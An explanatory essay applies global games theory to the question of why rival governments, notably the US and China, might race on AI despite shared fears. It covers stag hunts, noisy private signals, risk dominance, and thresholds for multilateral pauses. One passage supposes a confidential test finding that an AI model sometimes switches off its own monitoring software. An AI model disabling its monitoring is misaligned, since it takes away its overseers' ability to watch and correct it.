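# Global games and AI restraint: how rival governments act on private, noisy signals of danger

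## Why might two governments that both fear AI still race?

A global game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player decides whether to take an action that brings a greater benefit if others take it too. The benefit also depends on a fact about the world, which each player sees only through a private, slightly inaccurate signal. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, define it more abstractly as a game that chance picks from a class of games, with each player making a noisy observation of which game was picked. They showed, for two players with two actions each, that very small errors in these observations can leave one outcome where a model without errors allows several. Economists have since applied the idea to bank runs and currency crises, where people act partly on what they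 expect others to do. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, survey much of that work.

Two governments that develop advanced AI may be in a similar position. Each has some evidence of its own about how dangerous the technology is and must decide whether to hold back, and a government that holds back alone could put itself at a disadvantage.

The United States and China are the obvious example. Both want a decisive advantage, and each is sceptical of the other's strategy (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, where Xi Jinping called for closer coordination against the security risks of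 AI (People's Daily, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations, and added that American laboratories need to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

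Leaders have many reasons to talk about safety, so none of this proves that either government privately fears AI very much. But both might, and both might race anyway. A small model can show how that could happen without either government being reckless or confused.

### The restraint game

In the restraint game, two governments each choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain (hold back AI development for the sake of safety) or race (push ahead). The danger, written θ (theta), is the expected shared harm that one racing state adds for everyone. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a disaster with a harm of 60 gives θ = 6.

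A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a government. If both governments show restraint, each gets 0. A government that races alone gains an advantage, g, but bears the danger it creates, θ, so it gets g − θ. Its restrained rival loses position, l, and bears the same danger, because an AI catastrophe would harm both countries, so it gets −l − θ. If both race, neither pulls ahead and their two programmes create twice the danger, so each gets −2θ. In the running example, g is 4 and l is 10, values invented to illustrate the theory.

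| What the two governments do | Payoff to a government | θ = 2 | θ = 6 | θ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival restrains | 4 − θ | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| It restrains, its rival races | −10 − θ | −12 | −16 | −22 |
| Both race | −2θ | −4 | −12 | −24 |

The argument depends heavily on making l larger than g, and there is some reason to do so. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, studied how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another, and judged that the fear of being exploited drives the problem most strongly. One of Jervis's examples, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, fits the game closely. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, which in the restraint game means they thought l was small. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would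 almost certainly mean catastrophe. A similar fear could shape AI policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a risk of ten per cent or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

### Three ranges of danger

Suppose first that both governments know θ exactly. Against a rival that restrains, restraint yields 0 and racing yields 4 − θ, so restraint is better by θ − 4. Against a rival that races, restraint yields −10 − θ and racing yields −2θ, so restraint is better by θ − 10. The signs of these two differences determine each government's best response to its rival.

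When θ is below 4, both differences are negative, so racing is dominant, meaning that it is the better action whatever the rival does. At θ = 2, a government that races gets 2 instead of 0 against a restrained rival, and −4 instead of −12 against a racing one. Both therefore race and get −4 each, although each would have got 0 if both had restrained. A game in which each player has a dominant action and both end up worse off for taking it is called a prisoner's dilemma, and the restraint game is one for every θ between 0 and 4. Trust does not help in this range, because a government that is certain its rival will restrain still does better by racing.

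When θ is above 10, both differences are positive, so restraint is dominant. At θ = 12, a government whose rival races gets −22 if it restrains itself and −24 if it races too. Falling behind lowers its payoff by 10, but racing would lower it by 12 because a second racer adds to the danger.

When θ is between 4 and 10, the differences have opposite signs, so neither action is dominant. At θ = 6, for example, a government does best by matching its rival. If the rival restrains, the government gets 0 by restraining and −2 by racing (a gain of 4, less a danger of 6). If the rival races, it gets −16 by restraining (10 for lost position and 6 for the danger the rival creates) and −12 by racing.

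That leaves two pairs of actions at which neither government wants to move. If both restrain, either one would drop from 0 to −2 by racing alone. If both race, either one would drop from −12 to −16 by restraining alone. Each pair is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing its own action alone. Joint racing qualifies even though it leaves each government 12 worse off than joint restraint. (In a third equilibrium each government picks at random and races with probability one third, but the slightest shift in expectations tips the pair towards one of the other two.)

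Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis ranks the outcomes for a state from best to worst: everyone cooperates, it defects alone, everyone defects, it cooperates alone. The payoffs at θ = 6 follow that order, at 0, −2, −12 and −16. A prisoner's dilemma differs only in ranking defecting alone above everyone cooperating.

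People who disagree about which game describes AI may therefore be disagreeing partly about how dangerous it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing, and disputes it. In the restraint game, both readings can be correct at different levels of danger, with the border at g. The pattern does not depend on these particular payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed over time. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, a slower pace is the only equilibrium when risk is high, and both are equilibria in between.

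The middle range exists because one government's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the other. At any level of danger, the case for restraining is 6 points stronger against a rival that restrains than against one that races (θ − 4 compared with θ − 10). Actions with this property are strategic complements. *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Yildiz, gives the general condition that a player's gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one must not shrink when the other players choose higher actions. If l were smaller than g, the difference would change sign and the two governments' restraint would be strategic substitutes, meaning that a rival's restraint would make racing more tempting.

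### Why knowing the danger does not settle the outcome

The middle range may look easy. Joint restraint is better for both governments and both of them know it, so surely both will restrain.

Two governments that both fear AI may still race because restraint is risky if the rival races. At θ = 6, a government that restrains does 2 better than it would by racing if its rival also restrains, but 4 worse if its rival races. It should therefore restrain only if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is below one third. It can't work out that chance from the payoffs alone. The rival makes the same calculation, so its choice depends on what it expects the first government to do, which depends in turn on what it thinks the first government expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this regress with a couple who have lost each other in a department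 store. Each should go to a given floor only if sufficiently confident that the other will go there, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of confidence.

Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter in a stag hunt might fear that another will abandon the stag, even though catching it together is every hunter's first choice. The other hunter may not understand the situation, may give in to impulse at the sight of a rabbit, or may himself suspect that someone in the group is unreliable. Sometimes the parties do not even consider joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

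A model of complete information, in which everyone knows the payoffs and knows that everyone else knows them, therefore allows both racing and restraint and gives no way to choose between them. An analyst can attribute racing at θ = 6 to pessimism and restraint to optimism, but these explanations are weak because the model doesn't explain where the pessimism or optimism came from. Morris and Shin trace the difficulty to two simplifying assumptions: the underlying facts are common knowledge, and in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Together these assumptions let beliefs and actions match perfectly, whether both governments race or both show restraint.

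### What a private test result does to common knowledge

Two governments have common knowledge of a fact when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that each party know the fact. If every student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late, each may believe that nobody else has heard. Once one student announces it to the class, every student knows that the others know too.

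Suppose a government's experts run a confidential test on a company's unreleased AI model and find that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring software. The result is inexact evidence about the true danger, θ, because the experts ran a limited number of trials and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The government's estimate of the danger is its private signal, x, and the gap between that estimate and the true danger is noise, ε (epsilon). This is usually written x = θ + ε. The rival government has its own tests, with their own errors, and neither government sees the other's results.

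For example, suppose each signal can miss the true danger, θ, by up to 1 in either direction, both governments know this, and one of them gets a signal of 6. That government can be sure that θ is between 5 and 7, well inside the stag hunt range. But its rival's signal can also be off by 1, so the rival may have seen anything from 4 to 8. A rival that saw 4 would think θ could be as low as 3, where racing is dominant. So the government knows the danger is above 4 but can't be sure its rival knows this. A rival that saw 4 would also think the government might have seen only 2, in which case the government would be certain to race.

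More accurate tests postpone the problem but don't remove it. If signals can miss by at most 0.1, a government with a signal of 6 is sure that θ is at least 5.9. It is also sure that its rival is sure that θ is at least 5.7, and each further layer of "is sure that" lowers the guaranteed minimum by another 0.2. The minimum is 4.1 after ten layers and 3.9 after eleven, which is below the prisoner's dilemma border of 4. A smaller error allows more layers, but with any private error at all, the minimum eventually falls below 4, so it never becomes common knowledge that the danger exceeds 4.

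A government in this position has a test result that is evidence about AI and also its best evidence of what its rival saw and what its rival thinks the government saw. In the middle range, its choice depends on those guesses. Morris and Shin note that such layers of beliefs about beliefs are usually too complex to analyse. A global game keeps them manageable because they all follow from each player's signal and an error whose size and pattern everyone knows.

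Global games were built to determine whether this extra doubt makes the outcome even harder to predict, as one might expect. Each government sees only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the danger. The problem is to find how high that estimate must be before the government restrains, and whether there is only one such threshold.

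## How does private noise leave only one outcome?

In the restraint game with g = 4 and l = 10, a government restrains if its private signal of the danger is above 7 and races if it is below 7. This is the only way two rational governments can play. Carlsson and van Damme proved the general result behind this. The argument starts from the assumption that a government will not take an action that is worse for it whatever its rival does. Each government knows that its rival follows the same rule, and the rest of the argument is based on what it can conclude from that.

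### What a government infers from its own estimate

As before, each government's signal is x = θ + ε. The error, ε, now follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma), so about two thirds of signals fall within σ of the true danger, θ. The two governments' errors are independent. Before seeing its signal, each government considers all values of θ on the number line equally likely. No ordinary probability distribution can be spread evenly over an infinite line, but Morris and Shin point out that this causes no problem as long as the model uses only the beliefs that players hold after seeing their signals.

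With no prior leaning, a government's best guess of the danger is its own signal, x. Its best guess of its rival's signal is also x, but with more uncertainty, because both signals contain errors. These errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, so the gap between the signals has a standard deviation of σ√2, or about 1.4σ.

Suppose the rival follows a threshold strategy with cutoff k, restraining if its signal is above k and racing if it is below. A government with signal x then believes that its rival will race with probability Φ((k − x)/(σ√2)). Here Φ (capital phi) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below the number in the brackets. That number is the distance from the government's signal up to the rival's cutoff, k − x, divided by the typical gap between the two signals, σ√2. If x equals k, the distance is zero and the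 probability that the rival races is Φ(0), or one half.

Restraint beats racing by θ − 4 if the rival restrains and by θ − 10 if it races. So the government's expected gain from choosing restraint is

x − 4 − 6Φ((k − x)/(σ√2)).

Here x is the expected danger the government avoids adding, 4 is the gain from racing alone that it gives up, and 6 is l − g, the further loss from restraint if the rival races.

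For example, suppose σ = 1, a government receives a signal of 9, and its rival's cutoff is 10. The rival races with probability 0.76, so the government's gain from restraint is 9 − 4 − 4.56, or 0.44. It should therefore choose restraint even though its signal is below its rival's cutoff. With a signal of 8, the probability that the rival races rises to 0.92, and restraint is worse than racing by about 1.5.

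A higher signal strengthens a government's case for restraint because it indicates more danger and makes it more likely that the rival has also seen a high signal and will restrain. For any cutoff k the rival uses, the gain from restraint is therefore zero at exactly one signal, and the government's best reply is to use that signal as its own cutoff.

### Eliminating strategies from both ends

So far the rival's cutoff is an assumption, and the rival might not use one at all. Game theorists avoid this assumption with iterated elimination of dominated strategies. They first delete every strategy that calls for an action that is certain to be worse. Because the rival now has fewer strategies left, other actions may have become certain to be worse, so they delete the strategies that call for those too, and repeat until no more can be deleted.

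The first round assumes nothing about the rival. Restraint gains a government the least if the rival always races. The gain is then x − 10, so a government with a signal above 10 should restrain whatever the rival does. The gain is largest, at x − 4, if the rival always restrains, so a government with a signal below 4 should race whatever the rival does. These two ranges of signals are called dominance regions.

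In the second round, each government assumes that its rival is rational and has therefore followed the first round's reasoning, so the rival won't race at a signal above 10. The worst remaining case is a rival that races at every signal below 10, which is a threshold strategy with k = 10. With σ = 1, the gain formula is then zero at about 8.8, so restraint is now the better action at every signal above that. The best remaining case is a rival that restrains at every signal above 4, and even then a government does better to race at any signal below about 5.2.

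The rival might follow a stranger rule, such as restraining at 5 and racing at 9. But none of the rules it could still follow would make it race more often than a cutoff of 10 would, so an action that is best against that cutoff is also best against the stranger rule. Levin (2006) sets out the whole proof as a series of such worst cases in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*.

The third round requires the rival to be rational and also to know that the first government is rational, because it needs both to complete the second round and see that it should not race above 8.8. Putting k = 8.8 into the formula gives a new cutoff of about 8.1. Each later round adds another layer of knowledge about the other side's reasoning and narrows the gap again.

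| Round | What a government assumes about its rival | It restrains above | It races below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | The rival is rational | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | The rival also knows that the government is rational | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | The rival also knows that the government knows the rival is rational | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | One more layer | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Five more layers | 7.04 | 6.96 |

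The lower cutoffs mirror the upper ones because the gain formula is symmetric around 7. The two sequences can come to rest only at a cutoff that is the best reply to itself. To find it, set x equal to k and the gain to zero: k − 4 − 6Φ(0) = 0, which gives k = 7. No other value of k solves the equation, so the two sequences meet there, and every strategy except "restrain above 7, race below 7" has gone. (At a signal of exactly 7 either action will do.)

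This result is stronger than showing that the game has one Nash equilibrium, because that alone wouldn't explain how the players come to predict each other correctly. Here the governments work out each other's choices from the payoffs and the pattern of errors in their signals.

The elimination leaves one strategy, but the two governments can still act differently. If the true danger is 8 and σ is 1, each government has an 84 per cent chance of seeing a signal above 7 and restraining. Both restrain in about 71 per cent of cases, and in another 27 per cent one restrains while the other races. If σ is 0.1, a mismatch is practically impossible at a danger of 8, and mismatches are rare unless the danger is very close to 7.

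### Even odds at the threshold

The threshold in the last calculation does not depend on the size of the error. It is 7 whether σ is 1 or one millionth, because of what a government believes when its signal is exactly at the threshold.

A government that sees a signal of 7 and has no prior leaning cannot tell whether its own test overstated or understated the danger. Its rival estimated the same danger with errors of the same pattern, so the rival is as likely to have seen a number above 7 as one below. Since the rival restrains above 7, the government gives even odds that the rival will restrain. Van Damme and Carlsson make the same point in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) by ranking the errors. Each player's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so each of two players has a one-in-two chance of having the lower error.

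At even odds, the government is indifferent when ½(k − 4) + ½(k − 10) = 0, which gives k = 7. For other payoffs, the threshold is k = (g + l)/2, halfway between the lone-racer gain g and the left-behind loss l.

Whether only one outcome remains seems to depend more on players' beliefs about their rank than on how small the errors in their signals are. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, define a player's rank belief as the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. They show that a single action remains whenever the players are close to commonly certain of these rank beliefs, and argue that this condition drives the results in the global games literature.

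In a symmetric game with two actions, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best response to a rival who is equally likely to take either one. Harsanyi and Selten introduced this concept in 1988 to compare how risky equilibria are. In the restraint game, racing is risk-dominant when θ is below 7, and restraint is when θ is above 7. At θ = 6, for example, a government should restrain only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one-third, so at even odds it should race.

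Two rational governments can follow this criterion even when joint restraint would leave both better off. Van Damme and Carlsson use a bet to test intuitions about this. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both of you gain if both accept, but accepting only makes sense if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over.

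Harsanyi and Selten's full theory ranks an equilibrium that is better for everyone above one that is less risky, so it would favour joint restraint at θ = 6. Carlsson and van Damme's result favours the less risky equilibrium instead, without assuming that players care about risk itself. Each government maximises its expected payoff, and its preference for the safer action follows from the elimination.

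Private noise makes the outcome easier to predict, but not better. When both governments know that θ is exactly 6, they may race or restrain. When each has only a very accurate private estimate of 6, both will race and get −12 each, although joint restraint would give them 0. Levin likewise observes that in the general model, players who decide separately will often fail to coordinate on the efficient outcome.

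One objection is that real decision-makers do not reason through ten layers of what the other side knows. Morris and Shin reply that they don't need to. A player can estimate θ from its signal, assume the other side is equally likely to restrain or not, and choose the better action on that basis. In the restraint game, this crude rule means restraining when the signal is above 7. The assumed 50 per cent chance is usually wrong (with σ = 1, a government that sees 8 should give its rival a 76 per cent chance of restraining), but the rule leads to the same decision as the full reasoning. Sophisticated reasoning is therefore not necessary for the predicted behaviour, though this gives no reason to think that officials actually use the rule.

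### From an investment decision to the general theorem

Carlsson and van Damme give an example with two investors, which Morris and Shin and many lecturers have since reused. An investor who does not invest gets 0. One who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other does not. Investing is dominant when θ is above 1, not investing is dominant when θ is below 0, and each investor's threshold for investing is 1/2.

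The restraint game is the investor's problem on a different scale. Let t = (θ − 4)/6. Dividing the gains from restraint, θ − 4 and θ − 10, by 6 gives t and t − 1, the investor's gains from investing. The borders at θ = 4 and θ = 10 become t = 0 and t = 1, and the threshold of 7 becomes 1/2. An error of σ in the danger θ becomes an error of σ/6 in t.

The two games share only the incentives that determine each player's choice. An investor who stays out gets 0 whatever the other investor does, whereas a government that restrains suffers if its rival races. Joint investment is better than no investment only when t is above 0, but joint restraint is better than joint racing at every positive θ, including values below 4, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The shared harm makes miscoordination more harmful but doesn't move the threshold.

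Carlsson and van Damme's theorem is much more general than this example. As Morris and Shin state it, all eight payoffs in a game with two players and two actions may be uncertain, and they may differ between the players. Each player observes all eight with a small error. As the errors shrink towards zero, the strategies that survive elimination converge on a single one for each player. If the true game has only one Nash equilibrium, the players choose it. If it has two in which each player would lose by deviating alone, they choose the risk-dominant one. The shape of the error distribution doesn't affect which equilibrium they choose.

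For a game with one uncertain quantity and equal payoffs, like the restraint game, Levin lists conditions that are easier to check:

- The actions are strategic complements. In the restraint game this means that l is larger than g.
- A higher θ always strengthens the case for the same action, here restraint.
- Small changes in θ cause only small changes in the payoffs.
- There is a dominance region at each end.

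The noise must also be continuous, meaning that the errors do not bunch at particular values. The chance that both governments have exactly the same error is then zero, so one error is always higher, and the even-odds belief follows. If the governments start with some prior view of θ, the result holds only approximately and only for small errors. A government with an accurate signal considers only a narrow range of dangers possible, and almost any smooth prior is nearly flat within that range. The prior must stay fixed as the signals improve. Yildiz shows that if prior uncertainty and signal errors shrink together in the right proportion, the threshold can be anywhere between the two dominance regions.

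*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extends the result to games with more players and more actions. A single outcome still remains as the noise shrinks toward zero, but which one can depend on the details of the noise. Economists who study financial policy still use the approach on models with several equilibria, and *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026) is a practical guide to applying it.

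The governments also need not have the same payoffs. In lecture notes also called *Global Games*, Oyama (2024) gives a short proof for two players with different payoffs. The proof is based on how confident each player must be that the other will take the riskier action before taking it too. In the restraint game, a government must believe there is at least a (l − θ)/(l − g) chance that its rival will restrain. In the running example, this is two thirds when θ is 6. In the limit of small errors, both players switch at the value of θ where their required confidence levels add up to one.

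Suppose the first government has the usual payoffs but the second would lose 16 instead of 10 by being left behind. At θ = 8, the first needs to be one-third confident that the other will show restraint, and the second needs to be two-thirds confident, so both switch to restraint at about 8. Two governments like the first would have switched at 7, and two like the second at 10. The first waits for stronger evidence of danger because the second is more reluctant, and the second acts on weaker evidence because the first is more willing.

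The required confidence levels add up to one because of how the signals are related. As the signal error shrinks toward zero, the two cutoffs become almost equal but still differ by a fraction of that error. If the first government, at its own cutoff, sees a one-third chance that the second's signal is above the second's cutoff, then the second, at its own cutoff, must see a two-thirds chance that the first's signal is above the first's. Identical governments require the same confidence, so each level is one half, which is the even-odds belief again.

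### Why a tiny error differs from none

The threshold stays at 7 however small σ gets, but at exactly σ = 0 the middle range has two equilibria again.

With no error, the governments could coordinate on any cutoff between 4 and 10, such as 5. A government that sees 5.1 knows that its rival has also seen 5.1 and will restrain, so it does best to restrain too. If it sees 4.9, it knows that its rival will race, so it does best to race.

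Now suppose that σ is 0.01 and the governments try to keep the same cutoff of 5. A government with a signal of exactly 5 thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival saw less than 5 and will race. Its expected gain from restraint is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so it races. A government that sees slightly more than 5 also races, and its best cutoff is about 5.014. The rival can work this out and will raise its own cutoff a little further in response. The cutoffs keep rising this way towards 7, although it takes hundreds of steps to get close.

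With smaller errors, each round of elimination moves the cutoff less, but the rounds still converge on the same cutoff. When σ was 1, the second round lowered the upper cutoff from 10 to 8.8. When σ is 0.1, the same round lowers it only to about 9.75.

The jump at zero occurs because common knowledge fails. When errors had a maximum size, each further layer of "is sure that" lowered the guaranteed minimum danger. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so a government can't be sure of any minimum, and the layers have to be about probabilities. Morris and Shin use an idea from Monderer and Samet, who call a fact p-believed if everyone gives it a probability of at least p. It is common p-belief if everyone also p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

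Suppose σ is 0.01 and both governments have a signal of 6. Each is more than 99 per cent sure that θ is above 5. Each is also at least 99 per cent sure that the other is at least 99 per cent sure of this, and the chain continues in this way for 30 layers. The thirty-first layer fails because each layer uses up about 0.033 of the distance between 6 and 5. If σ is ten times smaller, the chain lasts for 304 layers. It is infinite only when σ is zero, because then a layer uses up none of the distance. Governments with 304 layers of near-certainty understand each other perfectly by any ordinary standard, but they still can't safely restrain together at 6, as they could if it were common knowledge that θ is above 5.

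Morris and Shin prove that in this kind of model, no belief that the danger is above a given level can be common p-belief for any p greater than one half. The reason is again the even-odds belief. A government whose signal only just exceeds some number gives its rival little more than a one-half chance of exceeding it too, so any higher confidence that both signals exceed it cannot hold at every level of beliefs about beliefs. At θ = 6, restraint requires two-thirds confidence that the rival will hold back, which is above this limit. The requirement falls to one half at θ = 7 and one third at θ = 8. Racing has the opposite requirements, so it remains the outcome below 7.

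The dominance regions affect what governments do even when both are practically certain that the danger is far outside those regions. With σ = 0.01, a government that sees a signal of 6 can almost rule out a danger below 5.9. It still races, because the chain of guesses about what the other side saw extends down to signals below 4, where a government is certain to race. Van Damme and Carlsson call this a "remote influence". Morris and Shin describe it as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences, and note that van Damme has linked it to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attack.

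If either region were missing, part of the elimination could not begin. Joint restraint at every signal would be an equilibrium if everyone knew that θ could not be below 4, and so would joint racing at every signal if everyone knew that θ could not be above 10. The theory therefore requires both governments to think that AI could be so dangerous that a government would restrain alone, even if it never is.

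The doubt must also be about something the two governments share. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their model with a version of the stag hunt closer to Rousseau's account, in which each hunter may come across a hare, independently of the others. Several equilibria can survive in that version.

The same is true of the restraint game. Suppose both governments know that θ is 6, but each has a small chance, unrelated to the other's, of having leaders who would race regardless. A government with ordinary leaders can still restrain if it expects an ordinary rival to do so, provided that the chance of reckless leaders is no more than one third. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium. Joint restraint at θ = 6 can therefore survive a 30 per cent chance that the rival is reckless, but not private errors in measuring the shared danger, however small. The risk of a reckless rival is fixed, so a government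 can weigh it once, whereas measurement errors also make each government doubt what the other has seen, and what the other thinks it has seen, until those doubts reach the region where racing is certain.

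## What changes when many must act together?

In the restraint game, each government has to guess what one rival will do. A halt to AI development might also require the cooperation of smaller powers that could continue development alone, and each government would then have to guess how many others will hold back. Economists have studied this problem most closely in currency crises, where a trader profits from selling a currency only if enough other traders sell it too.

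### How a currency peg falls

A government that pegs its currency promises to keep the exchange rate fixed. Speculators can bet against that promise by selling short, which means borrowing the currency, selling it, and buying it back more cheaply if it falls. Morris and Shin began *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998) with a puzzle about timing. Speculators broke European and Mexican pegs in the early 1990s, but by most accounts a coordinated attack would have worked at least two years earlier in Europe and perhaps a year earlier in Mexico.

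Their model has a very large number of small speculators. Each decides once whether to sell one unit of the currency short, at a cost of t. If the government gives up the peg, a seller gains R, the fall in the currency's value, minus t. If the peg survives, the seller loses t. A speculator who stays out gets 0.

The government acts last, after seeing how many speculators have attacked. Defending the peg costs more when more speculators attack, and less when the economy is stronger. So each level of economic strength, s, has a critical share of speculators, a(s), whose selling is just enough to make the government abandon the peg. This share is larger when the economy is stronger.

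As in the restraint game, there are three ranges. If the economy is very weak, the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. If the economy is very strong, the currency would fall so little that a short sale would not cover its cost. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", meaning the peg survives if nobody sells but falls if everybody does. When s is common knowledge and in this range, speculators will attack and bring down the peg if they expect an attack, but will stay out and preserve it if they expect calm.

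Now suppose each speculator sees s with a small private error. Morris and Shin prove that only one outcome then remains, as in the restraint game. The government abandons the peg whenever the economy is weaker than a single collapse point, s*.

They also suggest an answer to the timing puzzle. News that speculators interpret differently could set off an attack even if none of them thinks it reveals anything about the economy, because they would no longer have common knowledge that the peg can survive. Their examples include the rumours of political trouble in Chiapas before Mexico's 1994 crisis. This is an interpretation rather than a result of the model, in which speculators act only once.

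### What a player at the cutoff expects

To find the collapse point, Morris and Shin reasoned that a speculator whose signal is exactly at the cutoff gives even odds that the peg will fall, so R/2 must equal t. Heinemann (2000), in a comment with the same title as their paper, showed that this is wrong unless the critical share is one half. Even odds are the right belief about whether a single rival will act, but not necessarily about whether enough of a crowd will.

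The correct belief comes from van Damme and Carlsson's ranking of the errors, in which a player's own error is equally likely to have any rank. If a speculator faces four others, the number of them who saw a weaker economy than she did is equally likely to be any number from zero to four.

With a very large crowd, the share of others who saw a lower number is the speculator's own percentile in the ranking of errors. Anyone's chance of being in the bottom 40 per cent is 40 per cent, and the same holds for any other percentage. So the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If everyone attacks when their signal is below the same cutoff, a speculator at that cutoff believes every share of attackers is equally likely. In their survey, Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that someone with no reason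 to favour one possibility over another should treat them all as equally likely.

The chance that at least a share a of the crowd attacks is then 1 − a. When errors are small, the collapse point satisfies

(1 − a(s*)) × R(s*) = t.

The left side is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the payoff from success, and the right side is the cost of attacking. Morris and Shin accept this correction in their survey.

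It also changes the policy advice. For simplicity, suppose that a successful attack always pays 1 and that the peg falls when total sales reach s. If speculators can sell 1 unit in total and the trading cost t is 0.3, the collapse point is 0.7. Raising the cost to 0.4 lowers the collapse point to 0.6, so the peg survives in weaker economies. If the cost stays at 0.3 but speculators have 20 per cent more money, a smaller share of them can break the peg, and the collapse point rises from 0.7 to 0.84.

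In their 1998 paper, Morris and Shin concluded that when speculators are well informed, the stock of speculative money hardly matters and capital controls are far less effective. Heinemann concluded the opposite, because capital controls raise the critical share however accurate the signals are. The same formula shows why a government might want larger reserves that it never expects to spend. With very accurate signals, almost everyone attacks or almost nobody does, so extra reserves rarely defeat an attack under way and instead protect the peg by making speculators less willing to start one.

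Adding players does not always move the threshold. In a version of the restraint game with many governments, the gain from restraint might rise steadily from θ − 10 if no others restrain to θ − 4 if all of them do. A government at the cutoff expects half the others to restrain on average, so its expected gain is θ − 7 and the threshold is still 7. But the outcome becomes more predictable. At a danger of 8 with σ = 1, two governments have a 27 per cent chance of doing different things. In a very large group, the share that restrains is almost always close to 84 per cent, and the rest race.

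### A pause that needs enough members

When a joint effort either succeeds or fails as a whole, the threshold does depend on how many must act. Suppose many AI powers are considering a pause that holds only if a share q of them joins. The required share might depend on how far the powers outside the pause could get without the rest, and each party has a private estimate of q. A party that joins gets 1 − c if the pause holds and −c if it collapses, where c is what it gives up by joining. A party that stays out gets 0. These payoffs are invented for illustration, but the game is standard. Oyama (2023) solves it in *Global Games I* as the "regime change game".

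A party at the cutoff thinks that the share of others who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It therefore gives the pause a 1 − q chance of holding, and it is indifferent when

1 − q = c.

If the cost of joining, c, is 0.3, parties with accurate estimates join only when they think the required share is below 70 per cent. If c is 0.1, that threshold rises to 90 per cent.

With c = 0.3, a pause that everyone joined would leave each party 0.7 better off, even if it required all of them to join. If q were common knowledge, everyone joining would be an equilibrium at any required share up to 100 per cent, and so would no one joining. Small private errors in observing q rule out the pause whenever it requires more than 70 per cent of the parties.

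The most waste occurs when the true requirement is just above that limit. Suppose the parties' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each party then joins if its estimate is below about 73 per cent, slightly higher than before. If the true requirement is 69 per cent, about 77 per cent of parties join and the pause holds. If it is 71 per cent, about 63 per cent join, the pause collapses, and each party that joined loses 0.3 with no benefit.

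The ranking argument also works for small groups, which matters because the number of AI powers is limited. Suppose all the parties know how many members the pause needs, and each has a private estimate of the cost of joining. If the pause needs all n parties, a party whose estimate is right at the cutoff for joining sees only a 1/n chance that all the others will join. Two parties will both join if the cost is below 1/2, five if it is below 1/5, and ten if it is below 1/10. If the pause needs only eight of the ten, the cost can be as high as 3/10. Allowing for two absentees triples the cost the pause can withstand, because each party no longer has to worry about the most reluctant member.

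All of this assumes that parties outside the pause get none of its benefit. That might be true if the agreement gives its members something valuable, such as access to advanced chips. But a pause that prevents a global catastrophe protects non-members too, which gives them a reason to free-ride on others' restraint.

### One large player

The parties so far have been equal in size. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds one large trader to a crowd of small ones. The title refers to George Soros, the financier who quarrelled publicly with Malaysia's prime minister during the Asian financial crisis. The large trader controls a fixed fraction of the money available to attack the currency, and may be better or worse informed than the others.

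Their payoffs are the same as in the pause, so their results apply to it if q is the required share of total AI capacity rather than of parties. The table shows what their formulas give for a pause with c = 0.3 and very small errors.

| Large party's share of capacity | Pause holds up to this q if the large party is much worse informed than the rest | Pause holds up to this q if it is much better informed |
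|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 79% | 85% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% |

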